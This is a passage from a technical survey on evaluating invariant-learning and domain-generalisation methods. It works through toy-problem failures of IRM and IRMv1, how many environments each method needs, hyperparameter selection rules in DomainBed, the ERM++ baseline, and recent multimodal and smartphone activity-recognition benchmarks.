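At the correct predictor, X₁ alone, the gradient for the weight on X₂ is −20 in one environment and −40 in the other, so the penalty is 100. The gradients agree only if σ² drops out of both expressions, which requires θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, a predictor that outputs the spurious variable X₂. Its training error is 1 in each environment, while the correct predictor's errors are 10 and 20, so it has a lower objective at every penalty weight. No optimiser or tuning procedure can fix this, and it may explain why IGA did worse than ERM on the first linear unit test.

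Koyama and Yamaguchi work through a similar example in which the noise is constant and only the link from Y to X₂ varies. IGA correctly arrives at X₁, but only because its objective includes a gradient step. The penalty is zero at 2X₁ and not at X₁, so an experimenter who evaluated the penalty alone would wrongly conclude that the method fails.

A principle can also be too weak. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, each of which takes the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average target is 0.3X₁ given X₁ and 0.3X₂ given X₂. The predictors 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ therefore both satisfy IRM exactly, and IRM selects the one with the lower training error. The error of 0.3X₁ is always 0.94. The error of 0.3X₂ is 0.94 + 0.18θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3 and controls how often X₂ is zero. If θ is negative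 in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero and this predictor is no better than a constant. Adding training environments with negative θ doesn't help, because 0.3X₂ satisfies the invariance condition in every environment and still has the lower training error.

### Two bits that separate IRMv1 from IRM

The same paper reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, so one can find every solution by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and differs from Y with probability α in every environment. X₂ stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability β, which changes between environments.

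Consider linear predictors f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment if the average of f(f − Y) is zero there, which gives

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab=w_1a+w_2b .$$

This has to hold for two different values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂, which has two kinds of solution. If w₂ is zero, then w₁ is either zero or a, and w₁ = a is the correct predictor. If w₂ is not zero, then

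$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}} .$$

Léon Bottou, a co-inventor of IRM, contributed this closed form. These extra solutions use colour, yet their penalty is exactly zero. They don't depend on b, so adding more environments never eliminates them.

In this example, α = 0.1, and β is 0.2 or 0.25 in training and 0.9 at test. Then a = 0.8, and the extra solution with positive w₂ has w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = 0.331. The table gives mean squared errors.

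| Predictor | w₁ | w₂ | Error at β = 0.2 | Error at β = 0.25 | Error at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.607 |
| IRM, solved exactly | 0.800 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.765 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The paper's printed test error for ERM corresponds to 0.56 on this scale, but the weights it reports give 0.61. The order of the methods is the same either way.)

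IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test error. The full IRM constraint would have ruled out its solution. When the shape indicates +1 and the colour indicates −1, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so no single output is right in both. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would improve the fit in each environment, so it does not detect this mismatch.

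The diagnostic steps lead to the same conclusion. The correct predictor and the extra solution both have zero penalty, but their total training errors are 0.720 and 0.636, so the extra solution has the lower objective at every λ. By our calculation, if training starts at the correct predictor with λ = 1,000, the weight on colour grows steadily to about 0.3. With λ = 10,000 it stops at about 0.03. Looking only at whether training stayed near the start would then give the wrong diagnosis, because the objective is 0.71 there and 0.64 near the extra solution.

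Ordinary training sometimes got stuck in local minima on this problem, so here too Kamath and colleagues avoided relying on an optimiser and instead listed and compared every point where the gradient is zero. This rules out poor optimisation as the cause.

The extra solutions exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, so α must be below about 14.6% or above 85.4%. Standard Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so it can't reveal this fault. Even at α = 0.1, accuracy doesn't reveal it. All three trained predictors in the table follow the shape whenever shape and colour disagree, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. They differ only in confidence, which squared error measures.

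### How many environments a linear problem needs

Sometimes a method fails because the training environments don't contain enough information for it. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) work out when this happens to IRM in a linear classification problem with labels +1 and −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with a mean that depends only on the label, while the means of the spurious features also depend on the environment. The paper assumes unlimited samples and an exact solution of the IRM problem, so a failure can't be due to too few samples or inexact optimization.

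If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, then under mild conditions every useful linear solution to IRM ignores the spurious features. If there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the IRM constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the correct one. Solving IRM perfectly then gives a wrong predictor.

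A case with two spurious features shows why. Both have variance 1, and their means for the +1 class, which change sign for the −1 class, are as follows:

| Environment | Mean of first feature | Mean of second feature | Mean of their sum | Log-odds of +1, given a sum of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | s |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | s |
| Third | −1 | 0 | −1 | −s |

With only the first two environments, the sum of the two features has the same relationship to the label in both, so it passes as an invariant feature. The third environment reverses that relationship. No other combination of the two features works in all three environments, because its weight on the first feature would have to equal its own negative. So three environments are enough for two spurious dimensions.

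The linear unit tests have five spurious dimensions, so the threshold is six environments. IRMv1 came close to the oracle on the small-margin problem with that many. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues gives a threshold of seven for the same dimensions. IRM's theory predicts failure on the small-margin problem with the default three environments, so a bad score there is not evidence against the optimiser or the IRMv1 penalty.

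How many environments are too few also depends on the method, since ISR-Cov can work with two. Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions photographs have, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number to be much larger than the number of environments.

### Small samples and large penalties

Even when two environments share exactly the same relationship between shape and label, finite samples from them almost never will. A method that requires exact invariance may therefore be left with only a constant predictor.

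Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which the shape is wrong 25% of the time. To imitate sampling error, they then change these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and make similarly small changes to the colour rates. The strict version of the IRMv1 constraint selects the correct predictor with the exact rates, but with the altered rates it selects the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 itself behaves almost identically on both sets while λ is small, but as λ increases it suddenly collapses to zero on the altered set.

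We can estimate the λ above which the zero predictor beats a rule based on shape alone. With the altered rates, the best such rule has a total error of about 2.25 over the three environments, against 3 for the zero predictor. Its squared gradients add up to about 0.0002, so the zero predictor has the lower objective once λ exceeds roughly 3,700. A change of half a percentage point is about the sampling error to expect from 7,500 examples per environment. A larger penalty therefore doesn't always bring IRMv1 closer to IRM, and if a model collapses at high λ, experimenters should rerun the test with more data before attributing the collapse to the principle behind IRM.

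### Near-invariance in a nonlinear model

In the linear case, each new environment removes some of the freedom to use spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this intuition breaks down when the representation can be nonlinear. They construct a predictor that has two modes:

- Close to the centres of the training environments, it uses only the invariant features, exactly as the correct predictor would.
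- Everywhere else, it uses all the features, exactly as ERM would.

Almost all training examples fall in the first region, so the predictor's behaviour in the second barely affects the IRM penalty. With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1, at one setting of the construction, we calculate from the paper's formula that at most four in a million training examples fall outside the first region. A training set of 50,000 images would most likely contain none. In a new environment whose centre is far enough away, nearly all examples fall outside the first region. A typical example lies about 10 from its own centre. With three training environments and a distance of about 44 to the new centre, the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.98% of the test data. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets almost every test example wrong.

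The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it or that real networks resemble it. The paper's claim that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting therefore goes further than the theorem. The theorem does show that, in a nonlinear model, a tiny penalty on the training environments is not enough to show that the model ignores spurious features. The experimenter also has to measure the penalty, or the effect of changing the spurious features, on data far from the training environments.

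### Finding the failing part of a network

For a neural network trained on images, there is usually no correct set of weights to compare with. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, offer a partial substitute. They treat the network as a feature extractor followed by a simple classifier, keep the extractor fixed, and measure four errors:

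- E₀ is the error of the trained network on the training domains.
- E₁ is the lowest error on the test domains that any classifier of the same type can reach with these features.
- E₂ is the error on the test domains of the best single classifier for training and test domains together.
- E₃ is the ordinary test error of the trained network.

The test error splits into four parts. E₀ measures underfitting. E₁ − E₀ measures how much worse the features separate the classes in the new domains. E₂ − E₁ measures how far the training and test domains need different classifiers. E₃ − E₂ is the part that a better choice of classifier could have avoided.

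In an idealised version of Colored MNIST, two networks could both classify purely by colour, even though one has lost the digit's shape from its features and the other still encodes it.

| Part of the error | Features contain colour only | Features contain colour and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Poor separation in the new domain | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Different classifiers needed | 0.80 | 0.15 |
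| Avoidable by a better classifier | 0 | 0.65 |
| Total test error | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The networks have the same test error, but retraining the last layer could help only the network that kept the shape information. The negative entries arise because the reversed colour predicts the label very well in the test domain, so a classifier fitted there would use it. Galstyan and colleagues expect negative parts to be rare and saw none, but a test that reverses a shortcut can easily produce them.

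In their experiments, models failed for different reasons on different datasets. On their variant of Colored MNIST, in which each domain has its own random colours, the features separated the classes well within every domain, and the errors came from the classifier or from a mismatch between domains. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, the main problem for well-performing models was that the features separated the classes poorly in hospitals outside the training set.

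They then replaced the features with those of a fixed network trained on general photographs. ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and IRM's error was 8.1%. The best classifier they could fit to these features had an error of 6.2%, so any invariance method using them could improve on ERM only slightly. They also changed the network and its pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the features.

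The decomposition shows where an error arises but not why. For instance, severe underfitting could come from an excessive penalty or a poor optimiser. The decomposition also needs labels from the test domain, so it is suitable for examining a finished model but not for choosing one. Its estimates can also be wrong. On the validation hospital, one trained classifier had an error of 9.7%, below the supposed lower bound of 12.3%.

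### Leaving out and altering tests

Authors who use the linear unit tests rarely run all six unchanged. Koyama and Yamaguchi tested IGA on the cow and small-margin problems, with and without scrambling, and left out both versions of the first problem because its varying noise breaks their assumption. This reason is valid because it follows from their theory, anyone can check it against the published equations, and they state it in the paper. They also make clear in the abstract that their claim covers two of the three problems.

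Even so, a user would want to know how IGA does on the excluded test. The calculation above suggests that IGA actively selects the spurious variable in the first problem. Noise levels often differ between hospitals or measuring instruments, and a user may not be able to tell whether they do. Running the excluded test and labelling it "outside the assumptions" would have taken very little work.

The tests they did run also need a second look. These are some of their average errors:

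| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRM | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 5 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels, scrambled | 5 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Small margin | 5 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Small margin | 10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Small margin, scrambled | 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

IGA passes the cow problem, but so does ERM, which has no invariance penalty. The two also perform about equally on the small-margin problem. IGA is "competitive", as the paper claims, but the results give almost no evidence that aligning gradients helped. The ERM scores are also puzzling, because ERM failed both cow problems in the rerun with six environments described earlier. Both papers used the published code, so they presumably differed in tuning or training length.

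In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang and colleagues altered the small-margin problem to give ISR-Cov the differences in variance that it needs. They let the scale of the spurious noise vary between 0.1 and 0.3 and kept everything else the same. They reported results for both the original and altered versions, and the competing methods scored about the same on each, which suggests that the change did not simply make the problem easier. The paper also leaves out the two regression tests because its theory covers only classification.

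This is a good way to alter a test, but the sweep should include wrong values for the number of invariant dimensions, which both ISR algorithms take as an input. In a synthetic problem the experimenter can get this number from the equations, but a user with real data would have to guess it.

Researchers can legitimately leave out a test if their reason comes from the method's theory, applies whatever the score, and limits the paper's main claim as well as the experiment. The omission hides failure if they look for a reason after seeing a bad result, or if they go on to recommend the method for data where nobody can check the assumption. A reader of the finished paper often can't tell which happened.

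Authors can remove the doubt by declaring their assumptions and expected failures before they run anything. For each test, they would write down whether the assumptions hold, what score they expect and which result would count against the method. Existing theory is precise enough for this, as some cases with known results show:

| Test | What theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, small margin, three environments | Failure, since there are five spurious dimensions | Error of 0.49, close to chance |
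| IRMv1, small margin, six environments | Success, if the optimiser works | Close to the oracle in one study, average error of 0.14 in another |
| IRMv1, Colored MNIST with 10% label noise | Heavier reliance on colour than ERM | About twice ERM's accuracy gap |
| IGA, causes and effects | Reliance on the effects | Higher error than ERM |

We filled in this table after seeing the results, so it doesn't test the theory. A declaration dated before the results would test it, and would also make an expected failure informative. If a method passes where its theory predicts failure, something other than the theory explains its success.

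### What toy problems say about deep networks

It is fair to object that linear toy problems are weak evidence about deep networks, because they supply the features that a network would have to learn. The Camelyon17 results show that some of the worst errors arise in learning features, so a linear test can't reproduce them. A linear model also can't switch between two modes the way the nonlinear construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues does, so even a perfect score on all six tests would not rule out that failure.

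The usual defence of toy problems is that they can satisfy a method's assumptions exactly, so if the method fails there, its theory can't explain any success it has elsewhere. This argument is strong, but it applies only when the assumptions really do hold, including the one about the number of environments, and the optimiser isn't to blame. It doesn't apply to IRM's failure on the small-margin problem with three environments, because the theory didn't guarantee success there. It also doesn't apply to a failure that better tuning removes, such as the one De Bartolomeis and colleagues found.

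The two-bit problem qualifies because two environments are enough for exact IRM, the data are unlimited, and the solution involves no training. IRMv1's failure on it shows that IRMv1 is not a reliable stand-in for IRM. It doesn't refute the principle of IRM, and IRMv1 may still be useful for some other reason. IRMv1 beat ERM on standard Colored MNIST and in the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, and the two-bit result doesn't invalidate those findings.

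Experiments are needed to tell whether a toy failure carries over to networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the same noise rates as in their failing example. With the usual architecture, IRMv1 lost its advantage but did about as well as ERM, whereas the theory predicts that it does worse. The failure was clearer with a network that processes shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem. In a later study by Zhang and colleagues, IRMv1 also did clearly worse than ERM at these noise rates. The two-bit analysis therefore identified a setting in which IRMv1 has trouble with real images, but it did not reliably predict how badly it would do.

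## Tuning every method and the baseline fairly

De Bartolomeis and colleagues removed one failure on the linear unit tests just by tuning better. Uneven tuning can also make a new method look good if its inventors tune it carefully and leave the baseline at its default settings. A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing hyperparameters, and the usual machine learning rule doesn't work well when the test environment is unseen.

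### Choosing settings without the test domain

Normally, the experimenter sets aside part of the training data as a validation set, trains a model with each candidate setting and keeps the one with the best validation score. This works because the test data come from the same distribution. In domain generalisation, the test data come from a different distribution, and a validation set from the training domains contains the same spurious features as the training data.

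On Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the label better than shape does in the usual training environments, so an experimenter who selects models by validation accuracy will choose one that relies on colour. Even if the invariance penalty worked perfectly for some value of λ, the experimenter would reject the resulting model.

The length of IRM's warm-up phase raises the same problem. Shahtalebi and colleagues point out that there is no sound way to choose it without a representative test set, which a real user does not have.

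Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that choosing hyperparameters is part of the learning problem, so a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Some earlier papers did not describe how their hyperparameters were chosen, so the test data may have been used to choose them.

### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a software testbed, DomainBed, that applies the same three rules to every method.

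*Training-domain validation* splits each training domain in two, pools the smaller parts into one validation set and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.

*Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* chooses hyperparameters by imitating the real task, which is to predict in a new domain. With three training domains, the experimenter trains three models for each hyperparameter setting, each on two of the domains, and measures each model's accuracy on the domain left out. The experimenter then picks the setting with the best average accuracy and retrains on all three domains. This method assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from one common population of domains. It also takes a lot of compute, which is why Shahtalebi and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

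*Oracle selection* uses a validation set from the test domain. Unlimited access would make the result meaningless, because one could train on those data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each algorithm 20 queries, one for each hyperparameter setting. They train all models for the same number of steps and evaluate only the final version, which prevents stopping early when test accuracy peaks. They still do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods. An oracle score can be too high because it uses test data, or too low because 20 queries limit the search. They ask researchers to label such scores clearly and never to compare them with a baseline tuned without test data.

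### The DomainBed study

The first version of the study, from July 2020, compares ERM, IRM and seven other algorithms. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN are designed to make the distribution of the network's features match across domains. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG trains the network to adapt from some training domains to others.

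The seven datasets contain 31 domains. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits, are synthetic. The others are VLCS, PACS, Office-Home (everyday objects in four visual styles), Terra Incognita (wild animals photographed by camera traps in four places) and DomainNet (about 587,000 images in six styles).

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn and trained on the rest of its dataset. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that a lucky search would show up as variation between repetitions. They trained 45,900 networks in total, or 85 for each combination of algorithm, draw and repetition. Only 31 of the 85 are needed to hide each domain once, so most of the computing presumably went into leave-one-domain-out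 cross-validation.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Highest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. In the version published at ICLR, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) cover fourteen algorithms and reach the same conclusion. DomainBed numbers in this section come from the 2020 version unless stated otherwise.

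The selection rule affects the results more than the choice of method does. Switching from training-domain validation to oracle selection raises ERM's score by 1.9 points and IRM's by 3.2. A paper that compared IRM under oracle selection with ERM under training-domain validation would therefore report a gain of 2.2 points for IRM. When both methods use the same rule, IRM is one point behind under training-domain validation and 0.3 points ahead under oracle selection.

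ERM also beat the best previously published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, published scores had risen from 69.2% in 2017 to 84.5% in 2019, and their ERM reached 85.7%. They suspect that the larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain ERM's results. Some of the earlier rise may have come from similar improvements, since papers used different networks. They caution that their study does not refute the competing methods, some of which might beat ERM with the same advantages.

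### Colored MNIST under the three rules

On Colored MNIST, IRM scores 51.8% and ERM scores 52.0% under training-domain validation. Under oracle selection, IRM scores 70.2% and ERM scores 58.5%. These scores are averages over three hidden domains, which differ in how often colour is misleading.

| Selection rule | Method | Misleading on 10% | On 20% | On 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
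| | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle selection | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

Under oracle selection, the two methods differ only when the 90% domain is hidden. When either of the other domains is hidden, the 90% domain is part of the training data, so colour is nearly useless in the pooled data and ERM learns shape without help.

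When the 90% domain is hidden, IRM scores 65.2% under oracle selection, close to the 66.9% in the original paper. So at least one of the 20 settings usually produced a model that relied mostly on shape, but training-domain validation selected a model that relied on colour instead.

Leave-one-domain-out fails in a different way. Suppose the 10% domain is hidden and the 20% and 90% domains are used for training. Holding out one of these leaves only one to train on, so IRM has no domains to compare. A model trained on the 20% domain learns mainly that colour indicates the label, which is right for only 10% of the images in the 90% domain. A model trained on the 90% domain learns the reverse, which is right for 20% of the images in the 20% domain. These accuracies average 15%, so a setting that stops the model from learning anything looks far better, because it scores 50%. The measured accuracies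 of 46% to 50% suggest that leave-one-domain-out often chose such settings.

### How one domain can decide an average

Under oracle selection, IRM averages 69.2% across the seven datasets and ERM averages 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM averages about 69.0% and ERM about 70.7%. IRM leads by 35 points on the one Colored MNIST domain where colours are mostly misleading. This adds 1.7 points to its overall average, which outweighs its lower scores on four of the five photograph and drawing datasets. About half of IRM's deficit on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST comes from DomainNet, where IRM scores 36.0% and ERM 41.6%.

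MMD's first place under oracle selection is even less meaningful. On the same hidden domain, it scores 50.2%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. That is still above ERM's 30.0%, and the difference adds almost a full point to MMD's overall average, which is only half a point higher than ERM's. Without Colored MNIST, MMD falls behind ERM, by 70.4% to 70.7%. Oracle selection can therefore rank a model that has learned nothing above one that has learned the wrong thing.

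The ranking of IRM and ERM is also unstable. In Shahtalebi and colleagues' later tables, which cover fourteen algorithms and two gradient-masking methods, IRM scores 66.9% under oracle selection and ERM scores 68.7%. IRM still leads ERM by ten points on Colored MNIST, but its DomainNet score has fallen to 28.0%, with a standard error of five points.

Shahtalebi and colleagues also tested four methods on Spirals, a synthetic problem with 16 environments, where the effect of selection is much larger:

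| Method | Training-domain validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
| ANDMask | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

With oracle selection, even ERM nearly solves the problem, and IRM is five points behind it. With training-domain validation, IRM leads ERM by nine points and ANDMask leads it by 42. The training-domain results are the better guide for a user who has no test data. ANDMask's advantage here is that training-domain validation can find good settings for it, and the oracle results show little of this.

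### What a fair baseline needs

A comparison between ERM and another method isolates the method only if everything else is the same:

- **Network and pretrained weights.** Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the 18-layer ResNet-18, while DomainBed uses the 50-layer ResNet-50 for every method. A baseline score copied from an older paper usually comes from a weaker network.
- **Data augmentation.** Randomly changing the colours of training images makes a model less dependent on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, so augmenting only for the new method could produce the very effect that the paper credits to its invariance penalty. They used no augmentation on the two MNIST datasets, where the experimenter already knows which feature to remove.
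- **Search budget.** Both methods should get the same number of settings, and the ranges for shared hyperparameters such as the learning rate should also match.
- **Selection rule.** Both methods should use the same rule, with the same access to the test domain.

The amount of training data and the number of updates should match too, as the comparison of batch sizes on Colored MNIST showed.

Fixed rules still leave room for choices that favour one method. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, notes that researchers could use test results to choose the search ranges before running the standard protocol. Under that protocol, researchers also choose new hyperparameters for each hidden domain, while a real user needs one model for domains that nobody can list beforehand. A stricter protocol would fix the search ranges before anyone sees a test score and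 use one setting for all the hidden domains of a dataset.

### Equal budgets and unequal methods

Defenders of more complex methods can reply that giving every method the same number of trials favors those with fewer hyperparameters. On photographs, DomainBed searches four hyperparameters for ERM: learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout. IRM has the same four plus λ and the step at which the penalty becomes strong. DANN, which trains a second network to guess the domain from the features, adds at least five to ERM's four. Each method gets 20 random draws.

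A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. DomainBed draws λ from a range spanning six factors of ten and the switching step from a range spanning four, with each factor of ten equally likely. If IRM works only when λ falls within one particular factor of ten, 20 draws have a 97% chance of including a good value. If the switching step must also fall within one particular factor of ten, each draw succeeds with probability 1/24, and the chance that at least one of 20 draws succeeds is only 57%. Getting back to 97% would take about 86 draws.

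The search range can matter just as much, because no number of draws will find the best value if it lies outside the range. DomainBed's upper limit for λ is 100,000, while Zhang and colleagues used 1,000,000 on Colored MNIST.

Whether this makes an equal budget unfair depends on what researchers want to know. Someone choosing a method for a real project has to run the search, so an equal budget correctly penalizes a method that needs four times as many trials. It is less suitable for finding out whether a method can work at all. Researchers can answer both questions by plotting accuracy against the number of trials for every method, including ERM. They can estimate accuracy at smaller budgets without extra training by drawing random subsets of the completed trials.

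Trying more hyperparameter settings doesn't help if the selection rule is bad. On Colored MNIST with the 90% domain hidden, it makes training-domain validation more likely to select a model that uses colour well.

### ERM++ and the untuned parts of the baseline

DomainBed tuned only a few of the settings that affect ERM. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept ERM's loss and worked on the parts of training that the earlier baseline had left fixed:

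1. They train for longer. On many datasets, validation accuracy was still rising when the standard protocol stopped. ERM++ lowers the learning rate whenever validation accuracy stops improving and ends training at the third such plateau, with an upper limit of four times DomainBed's number of steps.
2. After using the validation data to set the length of training, they train again on the training and validation data together.
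3. They start from better pretrained weights.
4. They train the new final layer alone for a few hundred steps before changing the rest of the network, and they average the network's weights over the course of training. Both measures keep the model closer to its pretrained state.

ERM++ was tested on the five DomainBed datasets of photographs and drawings, using ResNet-50 and no test data for selection. MIRO keeps the features similar to those of the pretrained network, and DIWA and SWAD average weights.

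| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% |
| ERM with CORAL | 64.5% |
| ERM with MIRO | 65.9% |
| ERM with DIWA | 68.0% |
| ERM with MIRO and SWAD | 68.1% |
| ERM++ without retraining on validation data | 67.7% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| ERM++ with DIWA | 69.3% |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4% |

Better training raised ERM by 4.7 points, far more than any method gained over ERM in the 2020 study. Other methods also add less to this better-trained baseline. MIRO's gain falls from 1.7 points to 0.5, and DIWA's falls from 3.8 to 0.4. Researchers who tested only against the old baseline would therefore have credited these methods with improvements that simpler changes could mostly provide.

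However, the claim that ERM++ beats the earlier methods is weaker by the standards of a fair baseline. ERM++ leads the best of them by 0.8 points, but it starts from better weights, and its second round of training uses data that other methods usually use only for validation. Without that second round, it scores 67.7% and falls behind two of the earlier methods. The results with and without MIRO or DIWA are a better comparison, since both build on ERM++.

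The same caution applies to the even larger gain with ViT-B, a transformer network, where ERM scored 61.1% and ERM++ scored 78.6%. Earlier work had almost always started this network from CLIP's pretrained weights, while ERM++ starts from those of a newer model, DINOv2, so the gain reflects both better training and a better starting point. The study also doesn't establish whether invariance penalties would benefit from the improved recipe, because none of the methods it combines with ERM++ penalises differences between domains.

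*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pooled training is hard to beat partly because, on the standard image datasets, a single classifier works well in every domain.

### A multimodal benchmark from 2026

Most of this evidence comes from still images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tested ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets, covering action recognition, motor fault diagnosis, and sentiment recognition in speech and text. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, selected the best setting using the training domains, and then trained it with two more random seeds. The full study includes 7,402 networks and 95 combinations of training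 and test domains.

The table shows some results for training on several domains. The last column gives results for a model trained on the test domain itself. Dong and colleagues call this model an "oracle", but it is different from both the oracle predictor of the unit tests and oracle selection.

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
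| Actions in kitchens, three inputs | 63.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% (SimMMDG) | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, three inputs | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.4% (CMRF) | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. That fits sentiment analysis, where the best method gains one point and four of the eight do worse than ERM, but it fits the other tasks less well. Across the two action datasets and four combinations of inputs, specialised methods beat ERM's average in 60 of 64 comparisons. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each beat ERM in all ten averages for action recognition, fault diagnosis and sentiment. MOOSA, which adds training tasks that link the inputs, did so by 1.0 to 8.3 points.

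Their other conclusion, that no method is best everywhere, has stronger evidence. MBCD has the highest average on the kitchen videos for two of the four input combinations but comes last on motor faults, below ERM.

This result favours specialised methods more than DomainBed's does, but it doesn't show that their gains come from finding invariant features. The methods also add new training tasks, extra network parts or averaged copies of the model, any of which might help without removing a spurious feature. Across the ten averages, the eight methods beat ERM by an average of about 2 points, less than half of ERM++'s 4.7-point improvement over ERM on images. The benchmark has no comparably improved ERM baseline for multimodal models, so its results can't be used to separate these explanations.

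### Activity recognition from smartphones

In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026), Napoli and Borin varied the rest of the training process along with the method. They used phone motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. They trained on five datasets and tested on a sixth, or trained on three positions on the body and tested on a fourth.

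One study combined 13 training objectives, including ERM and ERM++, with four networks, five ways of setting the initial weights and four versions of each network's architecture. With three random seeds and several hyperparameter settings for each combination, this came to 410,400 runs. The study used the training domains to choose all settings and stopping points.

With standard networks and random initial weights, no objective significantly beat ERM in either kind of test. ERM++ came closest when the dataset changed, with a nonsignificant gain of 0.8 points. The search tried about 13 settings per combination on average, but the number varied by method. ERM has no special hyperparameters, so it presumably received fewer settings than most of the other methods. This imbalance is the opposite of the complaint about DomainBed's equal budgets, yet the more complex objectives still did not significantly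 outperform ERM.

Results over the whole search also show how much poor tuning can hurt performance. When the dataset changed, only 21% of runs with VREx, a form of REx, beat plain ERM, and their average was seven points lower than plain ERM's. With ERM++, 48% of runs beat plain ERM, and the average was 0.8 points lower.

Combining methods gave larger gains. The best combination for new datasets paired ERM++ with DDG, which modifies the network so that its filters adapt to each input. It scored 70.5%, 2.9 points above plain ERM. ERM with DDG scored 69.1%, so switching from ERM to ERM++ accounts for only 1.4 of those points. Fishr with DDG also scored 69.1%, so Fishr's penalty gave no improvement over ERM on the same network. For new body positions, the best combination gained 4.9 points, and one that included VREx gained 4.2.

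Napoli and Borin tuned each of the 260 combinations using only training domains, but ranked them by their accuracy on the test domains. The top scores therefore benefit from a form of oracle selection and probably overstate what a user would gain by choosing a combination in advance.

They also measured how much accuracy is lost through the choice of stopping point. They saved each model every 100 steps and compared the version with the best validation accuracy to the one with the best test accuracy. When the dataset changed, the ten best combinations that changed the objective, initial weights and architecture together beat plain ERM by 2.3 points when selected by validation accuracy and 4.3 when selected by test accuracy, so validation selection captured 53% of the available gain. When the body position changed, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points, so it captured 26%.

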